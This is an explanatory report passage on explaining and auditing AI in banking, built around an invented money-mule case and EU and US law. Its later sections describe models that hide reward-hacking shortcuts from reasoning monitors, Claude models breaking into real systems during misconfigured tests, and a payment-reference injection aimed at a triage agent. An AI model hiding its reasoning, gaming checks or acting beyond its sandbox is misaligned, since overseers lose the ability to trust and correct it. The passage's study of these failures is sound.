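Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argues that this is a common problem in the EU, where the law increasingly settles which organisation has to explain a decision without ensuring that it has the evidence. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, configuration and thresholds that shaped the result. A supplier can also update a hosted model, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently by autumn. In the example above,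 the bank's own developers overwrote the model, and a fingerprint revealed the change. If a vendor did the same, a bank that stored only scores would have no fingerprint to compare.

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with part of this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply (text from Osborne Clarke). Most free and open-source components are exempt. The requirement doesn't cover a bank that merely uses a finished product, so the bank has to negotiate its own agreement.

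Dupont and colleagues recommend guaranteeing both the financial institution and its supervisor access to the source code and models, even when another company develops or hosts them. They advise against buying a system if the customer gets only the finished model, with no way to rebuild it and no record of how the developers made it.

Some vendors will refuse to hand over code, but a bank can still get a usable audit trail. The contract should require the vendor to send a version number and a fingerprint with every score, keep each version for as long as customers can complain, and rerun old cases while the auditor watches. An independent company could hold copies in case the vendor goes bankrupt. The Act lets member states decide how a bankrupt provider's documentation stays available, but again it doesn't mention the model.

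### The supervisor's own tests

A supervisor that relies entirely on tests designed by banks has the same problem as one that relies on banks' explanations. Dupont and colleagues suggest two tools that supervisors can use themselves. One is a benchmark dataset, a collection of real or invented test cases that the supervisor runs through a firm's model. The other is a challenger model, a separate model whose outputs the supervisor compares with those of the firm's model.

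For mule detection, a benchmark might contain 1,000 accounts, half with planted laundering patterns and half with innocent activity, such as a student collecting house deposits. Running it at twenty banks would show which bank wrongly flags the most students, a comparison that no bank could make alone.

Test cases are hard to share across banks because banks store and describe their data differently. One model for detecting mule accounts may use phone logins while another has no such input. Dupont and colleagues found that some models for monitoring transactions produced a numerical score and others only a low, medium or high rating. Somebody has to translate the test cases for each bank, and if the bank does it, the test is no longer fully independent. A rigged model could also recognise invented accounts, so the supervisor should mix in real ones and change the set regularly.

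Challenger models take a lot of work to build. According to the same paper, building a credit model can take a bank tens of employees and several years, which is hard to fit into audits as the ACPR then carried them out. But a challenger can be useful without being as good as the original. Suppose a simple model finds strong signs of mule activity in 300 accounts that the bank's model scored below 0.20. The inspectors can then read those 300 files, some of which may belong to mules the bank missed.

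An archive of alerts doesn't include the accounts that the model should have flagged but didn't. One of the banks that worked with Dupont and colleagues had partly replaced its first-line staff with an algorithm, and realised that it might lose the ability to judge what the algorithm missed. It therefore had some of those staff keep labelling transactions by hand alongside the algorithm. A supervisor could ask to see such labels, and should be suspicious if a bank has none.

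By November 2025 the ACPR was using at least one tool of this kind. *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (Beau, 2025) describes LUCIA, which inspectors use during visits to banks. It analyses large volumes of transactions to assess how well a bank's anti-money-laundering models perform and whether they are suitable. Beau, who chairs the ACPR, gives no results from these inspections, so it is hard to know how often the tool has identified an inadequate model.

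Beau notes that the ACPR also oversees AI outside the AI Act's high-risk category, including systems that detect money laundering and fraud. So a supervisor may well test the mule bank's model independently under financial law, even though the AI Act does not require a log for it.

The ACPR was still working out how to audit AI more generally. It had set up a task force to prepare its legal work, internal organisation, cooperation with other authorities and audits. The planned audit method would cover how a firm governs a system, as well as the system's performance, robustness and cybersecurity. Beau says some subjects, such as explainability and fairness, are entirely new for a financial supervisor, and warns that firms cannot simply "tick boxes".

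Supervisors also lack people who can do this work. An inspector who reruns the 0.86 alert needs to understand the software, the statistics and the rules on blocking accounts, and few people know all three. Beau expects the ACPR to need help from research institutes, from a pool of technical experts that the French state should set up for all the authorities enforcing the Act, and possibly from private compliance companies. Using private companies would require strict rules on conflicts of interest, since a company that sells compliance software to banks might otherwise inspect its own customers.

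## What to tell the people the system judges

The auditor reopened the 0.86 alert after eight months, but the student needs to pay the rent this week. Staff use an explanation to do their jobs, while the student needs one to understand what happened, correct any factual errors, or contest the decision. The student also knows things the bank doesn't, such as who the six payers are, and a good letter prompts the student to provide that information.

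### What affected people ask

For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues asked 24 people to decide whether an organisation should adopt an AI system. They recruited the participants at a job agency and in an apartment complex that houses mainly retirees. Some participants considered a system that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work, and others considered a health wristband for older people in care. Each participant had two 15-minute rounds to ask questions, which a researcher answered aloud.

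In one study, participants who thought a system was risky wanted to know the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. The answers made participants more confident, but some had trouble judging how well they had understood. None of them was contesting a decision about themselves, so the study can't show what somebody with a blocked card would ask first. It does suggest the student will want to know why the bank screens accounts at all, which a list of model inputs wouldn't explain.

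A SHAP chart would probably not help the student. Schmude and colleagues cite a survey experiment on automated financial advice in which SHAP explanations did not improve users' understanding or help them decide how much to trust the system. In another study they cite, lay people preferred pictures to text but had difficulty reading the pictures correctly.

Conversation may work better. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained an Austrian system for scoring jobseekers to 30 people through text, dialogue or an interactive display. They recommend dialogue because it engaged people more and showed the researchers what each person had understood. The bank can't talk with every customer, but it can print on its letters the phone number of someone who can answer questions. Before it uses a new letter, it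 can also ask a few customers to explain the draft in their own words, as the participants did with the scoring system.

### The €10 phone contract

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading ruling on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU issued in 2025.

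A mobile operator refused a woman a contract that would have cost her €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

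The Court of Justice of the EU asked for a less technical explanation. The agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, and the agency cannot refuse to explain the system because it is complex. A national court could accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

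The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, but a company can still choose the most flattering of many true counterfactuals. The applicant can't detect this, so someone with more access has to be able to check.

Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A bank may still be allowed to withhold its threshold from an applicant, but it can't make that decision alone.

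This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The student's position is less clear, because an investigator decided to block the payments. If she and her colleagues confirm nearly every alert without checking it, the student could argue that the model made the decision.

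### Article 86 and the changes under way

The EU AI Act covers some decisions that people make with an AI system's help. Under *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

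This would help an applicant whose loan a human officer refused based on a credit score. It probably wouldn't help the student, because the mule model is not high-risk under the draft guidelines. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law grants the same right, and EU or national law can restrict it. A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore add little to the GDPR. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, says the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions.

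It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the page predates the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III and take effect in December 2027. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, but a careful bank would answer requests for explanations now.

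The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, including changes to Article 22, which covers automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A first compromise draft among the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

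The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). For now, the right that the court interpreted in C-203/22 is unchanged.

One part of the package could still affect people who ask for explanations. A June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) gives more detail on when a company may refuse an abusive request for access to personal data. Its examples include people who hope to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. A bank could be tempted to treat persistent customers as abusive even when they only want to know why a payment failed.

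### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, in a letter called an adverse-action notice. Two circulars from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the official sample forms when the listed reasons don't fit the case. For example, a lender that refused an application because of failed direct debits can't tick "insufficient income".

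The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* notes that the 67 documents withdrawn that day were guidance without the force of law. The duty to give specific reasons remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center's library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn but not the CFPB's 2023 circular, so the 2023 circular appears to be still in effect.

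An American applicant gets reasons, or at least notice of the right to them, without having to know about data protection law. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rules also cover only credit, so they wouldn't help a student whose current account the bank had blocked.

### A notice for a refused loan

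Suppose the invented bank's loan model turns down an application for €8,000. The notice might read:

> Our automated system has refused your application for a loan of €8,000 over three years. No employee has reviewed the decision yet. Two things counted most against you. You already repay €740 a month on other loans, out of an income of €1,900, and three direct debits from your account failed between June and September because there was too little money in it. The system would have accepted an application for €5,000 over three years, with everything else the same. This is not an offer of a loan. The system used your income, your existing loans, the last 12 months of payments on your account and a credit agency's report. If any of this is wrong, or if there is something we should know, you can call or write to our loans team, and a loan officer who can change the decision will review your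 application. You can also ask for a copy of your data, complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The loan officer who reviews the case sees a different version:

| Loan officer's screen | Applicant's notice | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 0.41 and a pass mark of 0.55 | Neither figure | The applicant can't check the score, and the bank treats the pass mark as a trade secret, which an authority or court can still demand |
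| Ten SHAP contributions | Two reasons in plain words | The applicant needs facts to correct or dispute |
| How similar borrowers repaid | Nothing | The information concerns other customers |
| Default rate among accepted borrowers with scores just above the pass mark | Nothing | The bank never lent to the people it refused, so it doesn't know how many would have repaid |
| No other loan amounts | The result for €5,000 | The applicant can still ask for less |

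The bank should get the €5,000 figure by rerunning the model, and it must take both versions from the same run. An auditor should compare a sample of letters with the matching screens, in case the shorter version leaves out a discriminatory reason.

### When the bank has to keep quiet

The loan applicant gets less detail than the officer, but the student may be told almost nothing. Under the ban on tipping off in the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported or will report a suspicion, or that an analysis for money laundering is or may be under way. A mule who learns of a report can warn the recruiter, who can then move the rest of the money.

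The matrix gave the student a level-2 explanation without thresholds. That entry works only as long as the letter doesn't reveal a report or an analysis, so the bank can't simply copy reasons from the investigator's screen. It can still describe its monitoring to all customers in advance, in its privacy notice, because a general description reveals nothing about any one of them. EU payment law also requires it to tell a customer that it has blocked a card and why, unless other laws or security reasons prevent it from giving the reasons. And it can ask questions:

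> We have paused payments from your account. Please tell us what the money you received on 3 and 4 October was for, and send us a document that shows this, such as a contract or an invoice. If you have an urgent bill to pay, call us today.

An honest student would know to send the tenancy agreement, even though the letter doesn't mention the six new payers, the speed of the transfers or the phone. The bank should use the same wording whether or not it has reported the customer. If it gave full reasons to everyone except the customers it had reported, mules would soon learn that a vague letter meant they had been reported.

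Sometimes just asking a person for information would reveal that they are under suspicion. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, lets a bank skip customer checks if it reasonably believes they would alert a suspect, and file a report instead.

Silence does the most harm when the bank has a fact wrong. If the student bought the phone second-hand, saying so would explain the link to the reported account, but the student has no reason to mention it without knowing that the phone matters. The bank could ask all customers with paused payments "How long have you had the phone you use for banking?" as part of a routine security check. The investigator should also look for innocent explanations herself, since nobody else will raise them.

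### Who can check, and how to challenge the hold

The directive's preamble offers a partial substitute for an explanation. A customer who can't see the data behind a suspicion can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed that data lawfully. The authority can confirm that it has made the necessary checks and tell the customer whether the processing was lawful. The authority needs the archived alert to make these checks.

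Such a check may not settle what the student cares about, because the bank could have processed every payment lawfully and still drawn the wrong conclusion. That mistake is better corrected by a second investigator at the bank who had no part in the first decision and can see both the full screen and the student's documents. She should have the power to lift the block and a deadline, such as the seven days in India's new rules.

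If she upholds the block, the next step depends on who ordered it. If the bank acted on its own, the student can complain formally, go to an ombudsman or similar body where the country has one, and ask a court to release the money. If the financial intelligence unit, a prosecutor or a court ordered the freeze, the bank can't lift it, and the student has to challenge the order itself. In either case, the student can ask for money for rent and food before anyone decides the main question. A lawyer has little to argue with if they know only that payments have stopped. According to a manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), an explanation is "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or suing.

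A new EU regulation on money laundering, which applies from July 2027, will improve matters slightly. Customers will be able to get an explanation of decisions that banks make through automated or AI processes, and to challenge those decisions, except in relation to a suspicion report.

### How little is too little

The French supervisor was willing to let customers be told little when it judged the risk low. In the asset-freezing example, where people still made the decisions, Dupont and colleagues saw no requirement to explain the algorithm's behavior to the person affected.

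Télécom Paris objected that the ACPR underestimates what individuals need. Its commentary overstates the disagreement a little, because it describes the ACPR as giving customers only the lowest level of explanation, when the ACPR gave level 2 to people who ask for an insurance quote. But it also cites a Dutch ruling that people have a right to understand a model even if humans validate its recommendations.

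The commentary doesn't name the case, but its description fits the *SyRI* judgment of the District Court of The Hague from February 2020. SyRI combined data from public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and officials then decided whether to investigate. The Dutch state kept the risk indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. The court found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because it was not transparent and verifiable enough.

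That is narrower than a general right to understand every model. The court struck down legislation that authorised a state system, and its judgment doesn't bind a private bank in another country. The mule bank still has reason to worry, because it also flags people, leaves the decision to an employee and keeps its indicators secret so that criminals can't adapt.

C-203/22 is now a stronger argument against level 1 than the Dutch case. When an automated decision has serious effects, the person has a right to an explanation of the result, so a general description of the system and its inputs is not enough. Level 4 alone would also fail, because hardly any customer could understand it. The ACPR's level 1 remains reasonable for customers whom the decision does not seriously affect. The student is seriously affected and may get even less than level 1 after a report, so the bank should not keep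 the block in place without having somebody independent of the first investigator read the whole file.

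## Explaining general-purpose models and AI agents

Reading a whole file takes time, so the mule bank might buy a triage agent to do some of the reading. The agent consists of another firm's large language model and ordinary software that lets the model open the bank's records. When the 0.86 alert arrives, the model receives it with a list of permitted actions and picks one, such as opening the six payments. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks the next action. After perhaps 15 steps, the model recommends closing the alert, questioning the student or blocking the account, and writes a paragraph of reasons. The investigator still makes the decision.

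The methods that worked for the mule model don't work as well for the agent. SHAP could divide the mule model's score among a fixed list of inputs, but the agent has no such list. Its input is thousands of words that differ for every customer, and many are there only because of an action the agent took earlier. Software can estimate how much each word influenced the next one the agent generated, but a list of several thousand tiny contributions wouldn't help an investigator.

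If the developer offers the model only as an online service, the bank can't look inside it either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say large language models are often difficult to explain. The developer built a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks, and may never have tested it on money mules.

The agent can, however, produce a fluent answer when the investigator asks why it recommended a block. This is riskier than having a language model explain another model's score, because a bank can check that explanation against a table of SHAP values but has no such table for the agent's answer.

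### Why written reasoning can be unfaithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, influences the answer because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. But much of the model's computation never appears in the text, so the written reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and current ones may do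 better or worse. But such hints would be common at the bank. If an earlier investigator had left the note "probably a mule" on the student's file, the agent might follow it and cite only the payments.

Training can make the omissions worse. Developers reward models for answers that pass automatic checks, and a model can learn to pass them with shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

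Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent even as its mentions of them declined, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone monitoring the run by counting these mentions would have concluded that the model was behaving better when it was probably behaving worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often other models hide things. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

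In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen the same pattern when they deliberately penalised such thoughts. A developer who does this loses a useful way to detect shortcuts. Before any penalty, a second model that read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the actions.

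A bank could repeat the mistake with good intentions. Suppose its lawyers object that the agent's reasoning sometimes mentions a customer's nationality, and the supplier trains the agent on reviewers' ratings until the mentions stop. The bank's files would look better, but the bank could no longer tell from them whether nationality affects the recommendations.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist when the model came out. A bank that chooses an agent because its reasoning looks tidy might therefore be choosing the model most able to leave things out of that reasoning.

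The reasoning is still worth reading. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when a task is hard enough that they must write out the steps. An investigator should treat the agent's reasoning like a tip from a colleague, which is a good reason to open a record but not to block an account.

### Evidence, actions and changed facts

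Cited evidence is the easiest alternative to build. The agent cites a record for every factual claim, and ordinary software checks that the record exists and contains the stated amount or date. This catches invented payments but not one-sided selection of evidence, since the same six payments could fit either a money mule or a student collecting a house deposit.

A record of the agent's actions helps with selection, because it shows what the agent never looked at. The software that carries out the actions should write this log, as a log written by the model would have the same weakness as its reasoning. Suppose the student had messaged the bank on the Friday before the alert to say that deposits for a shared house were on their way. The investigator could compare the agent's note with the log:

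| What the agent wrote | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The six payers have no connection with each other | It opened the six payments but never searched for links between the payers |
| This phone has logged in to a reported account | It opened the login history, which contains that login |
| The customer has not explained the money | It never opened the customer's messages |

Only the second statement has any support. The third, which claims that something didn't happen, is false. A citation check would miss this because there is no record to cite for such a claim.

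Logs are useful only if people can find the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was found only in August, when staff were collecting material for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. It found nothing else as serious. A bank with a few thousand alerts a year has an easier task, but it should store the agent's logs by customer and alert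 from the start rather than rely on another agent to find them later.

The third kind of check is to change a fact and see whether the answer changes. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the bank has to run each version several times. The results for the student's file might be:

| Change to the file | Runs that recommended a block |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 20 |
| Link to the reported account removed | 16 of 20 |
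| Money still in the account | 5 of 20 |
| Different names for the six payers | 8 of 20 |

If the agent had named the phone as its main reason, the second row would cast doubt on that claim. It wouldn't prove the claim false, because the other signs may be enough on their own, just as the mule model still scored the account at 0.83 without the link. The validator could repeat the test on accounts where the phone is the only warning sign.

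The last row is much more worrying, because the payers' names should make no difference and a drop from 17 to 8 is unlikely to be chance. If the agent's reasoning never mentions names, the investigator couldn't discover their effect from the file. She also can't run 80 tests on every alert, so the validator should run them on a sample before launch and after every change of model.

He should also try changes that a criminal could make. Anyone who pays money into an account can type "house deposit, already verified" into the reference field, and the agent will read it. If that gets alerts closed, recruiters will soon tell their money mules about it.

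### A design for money-laundering triage

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, April 2026) describes a design that combines citations with changed facts to triage anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts. Software first collects a small bundle of evidence: the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the reason for the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It may cite only items from the bundle, and must list separately the evidence against its recommendation and any missing information. A checker rejects invented citations and wrong amounts, and sends the text back for correction.

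The system then tests the reasons by removing evidence that the model cited as important or by altering a fact, such as a suspicious link between accounts. The recommendation and the reasons should change accordingly. If the model still cites a record that has been removed, the citation did not show what the recommendation was based on.

Real bank data is confidential, so the researchers used synthetic data. Their main dataset, SynthAML, contains over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, sampled from a statistical model that its creators had fitted to data from the bank Spar Nord. They also used AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. They trained on the earliest 70 per cent of alerts, tuned on the next 10 per cent and tested on the latest 20 per cent.

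| System | Precision | Recall | Citations that exist | Sentences backed by cited evidence | Correct response when key evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | | | |
| Decision trees | 0.42 | 0.66 | | | |
| Network model | 0.46 | 0.71 | | | |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With evidence bundle | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| With bundle and changed facts | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

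The language model alone was less accurate than a conventional model made of decision trees, and more than a third of its citations referred to nothing. Adding the evidence bundle fixed most of that. The tests with changed facts slightly improved accuracy and did more to improve how the system responded to missing evidence. The best version still failed to respond properly in about a quarter of those tests, although nearly all its citations were real. A bank that checked only the citations would have thought the explanations much better than they were.

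These results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The full system uses tests with changed facts to choose its output, so it had an advantage in an evaluation that used similar tests. A separate rules engine or scoring model decides whether a changed fact should have changed the outcome, and it can be wrong. A sentence counts as backed if the cited record contains its names and numbers, so "six new payers, a classic sign of a mule" would pass even if the second half were false.

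The researchers also wrote the policy documents and generated the past case notes from the data, so both are tidier than they would be in a real bank. The datasets only distinguish suspicious from normal alerts, so the researchers had to create the "monitor" category. They don't give margins of error. They also don't name the language models, and they refer to a section that the paper doesn't contain for the details of the changed-fact tests, so nobody could reproduce the table from the published description.

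No investigators took part, so the study can't show whether people decide better with these explanations. Torres and colleagues recommend that a bank first run such a system on its past alerts, then deploy it with a person approving each decision. They also suggest reserving the full procedure for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, because the repeated runs are slow and expensive. The mule bank could follow that advice for the student's alert, but the other alerts would need spot checks, or nobody would notice errors in how they were handled.

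### Hsu's case for judging decisions

The workings of a language model are hard to explain, and Michael Hsu, a former acting US comptroller of the currency, has argued for a more decision-focused approach. According to Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*, he wants banks and regulators to move away from academic analysis and use techniques that exploit the unusual nature of language models. US model risk guidance leaves out generative AI, so banks have to choose a method for themselves.

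At the mule bank, a decision-focused test could check whether a competent investigator would defend the recommendation on the records available. The validator can ask a language model follow-up questions or rerun it with altered facts, which is hard to do with a colleague who remembers the case. Banks also judge investigators by their decisions. A manager reads an investigator's file and looks at how her cases turned out, without examining how her brain works. Bordt and colleagues similarly concluded that auditors learn more from testing a model's decisions than from reading its explanations.

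Supervisors may not accept this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities, and are unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. They cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which points out that people can't critically assess a result they can't understand, explain or reproduce. A result is hard to reproduce when the model recommends a block in 17 runs out of 20.

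Testing decisions also covers only the situations that testers thought of. The agent might handle every house deposit correctly and then fail when recruiters start paying mules through a new kind of app. A validator who knows how the model works may be able to foresee such failures. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, the insurance supervisors' paper on AI offers a partial remedy: a system that can't be relied on in unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

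The legal objection is harder to answer. If a court treated the block as an automated decision, the student could ask for the explanation that C-203/22 requires. Neither evidence that the agent is right in 95 per cent of cases nor a paragraph the agent wrote about itself satisfies that request. Hsu's approach is a sensible way to decide whether investigators may use the tool, but it can't supply the explanation that the bank may owe a customer.

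### What the developer documents, and for whom

The bank's validator will also want to know what kind of model the agent is built on. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, with exceptions for some open-source models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. Its Model Documentation Form has tick boxes in each field to show whether the information is for the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (the firms that build AI systems on the model).

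| Subject | What downstream providers get | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, versions, release dates, architecture, size, types and maximum size of input and output | Main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of AI system, technical requirements for integration | |
| Training | | Stages and methods of training, what the developer optimised for, reasons for key decisions |
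| Data | Type, origin and methods of curation | How the developer obtained and selected the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias |
| Resources | | Training time, computing power and energy |

Downstream providers should receive the information in their column without having to ask. The AI Office has to request its information, and national authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what the authority needs for its task. The main case given in the code for national authorities is checking a high-risk system that one firm has built on another firm's model.

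Some of the form's routine fields are useful to the bank. If a customer's file is longer than the maximum input, the agent can't read all of it at once, and the investigator should know which part it left out. The version names let the bank record which model handled the student's alert. The field for intended uses is much less useful because the form suggests about 200 words, which a developer could fill with general terms such as "data analysis" and "customer support".

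The form has no field for error rates on a particular task or for how far the model's written reasoning can be trusted. If a developer had penalised what its model wrote in its reasoning, as happened in Google's run, that would belong under training, which the bank doesn't see. The bank would therefore miss one of the facts that most affects how the investigator should read the agent's explanations.

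The code does let a downstream provider ask the developer for further information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally reply within 14 days. The bank should ask directly whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning. A bank that buys a finished agent isn't a downstream provider, so it should have its supplier ask.

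### System cards, risk reports and their private versions

Developers also publish documents for everybody. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes a new model's tests and known risks. These documents vary greatly. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google had published its document weeks after releasing the model, and that a governance expert called it "meager". By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) ran to more than 90 pages and included sections on tests by outsiders.

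A long system card is not necessarily a reliable one. *nostalgebraist's shortform* argues that a company that released a deceptive model after wrongly believing its own checks would publish a card much like the one for Claude 4 Opus. Someone outside the company has to see more than the card to tell whether this has happened.

Anthropic has tried this with its risk reports, which argue that the danger from its models is acceptably low. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this case through numbered claims, each with its own evidence, and has a section on limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the public version is 186 pages long and raises its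 rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

The public version leaves things out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the public version moderately reassuring, assuming the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Its readers could not check that assumption, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the internal version.

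In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

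The examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public didn't change that overall rating, but they led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone using the public version to predict future risk might expect monitoring to keep it low as models improve, but the reviewers' reason for calling the risk low no longer holds once the models become more capable.

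The review is limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on what the company had chosen to include in it. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same.

Wording also mattered in the part of the same report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, thought it more likely too high than too low, and added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a figure like 1.3. In its *Review of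 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can catch simpler faults too. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, it found that a summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

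Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more information. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

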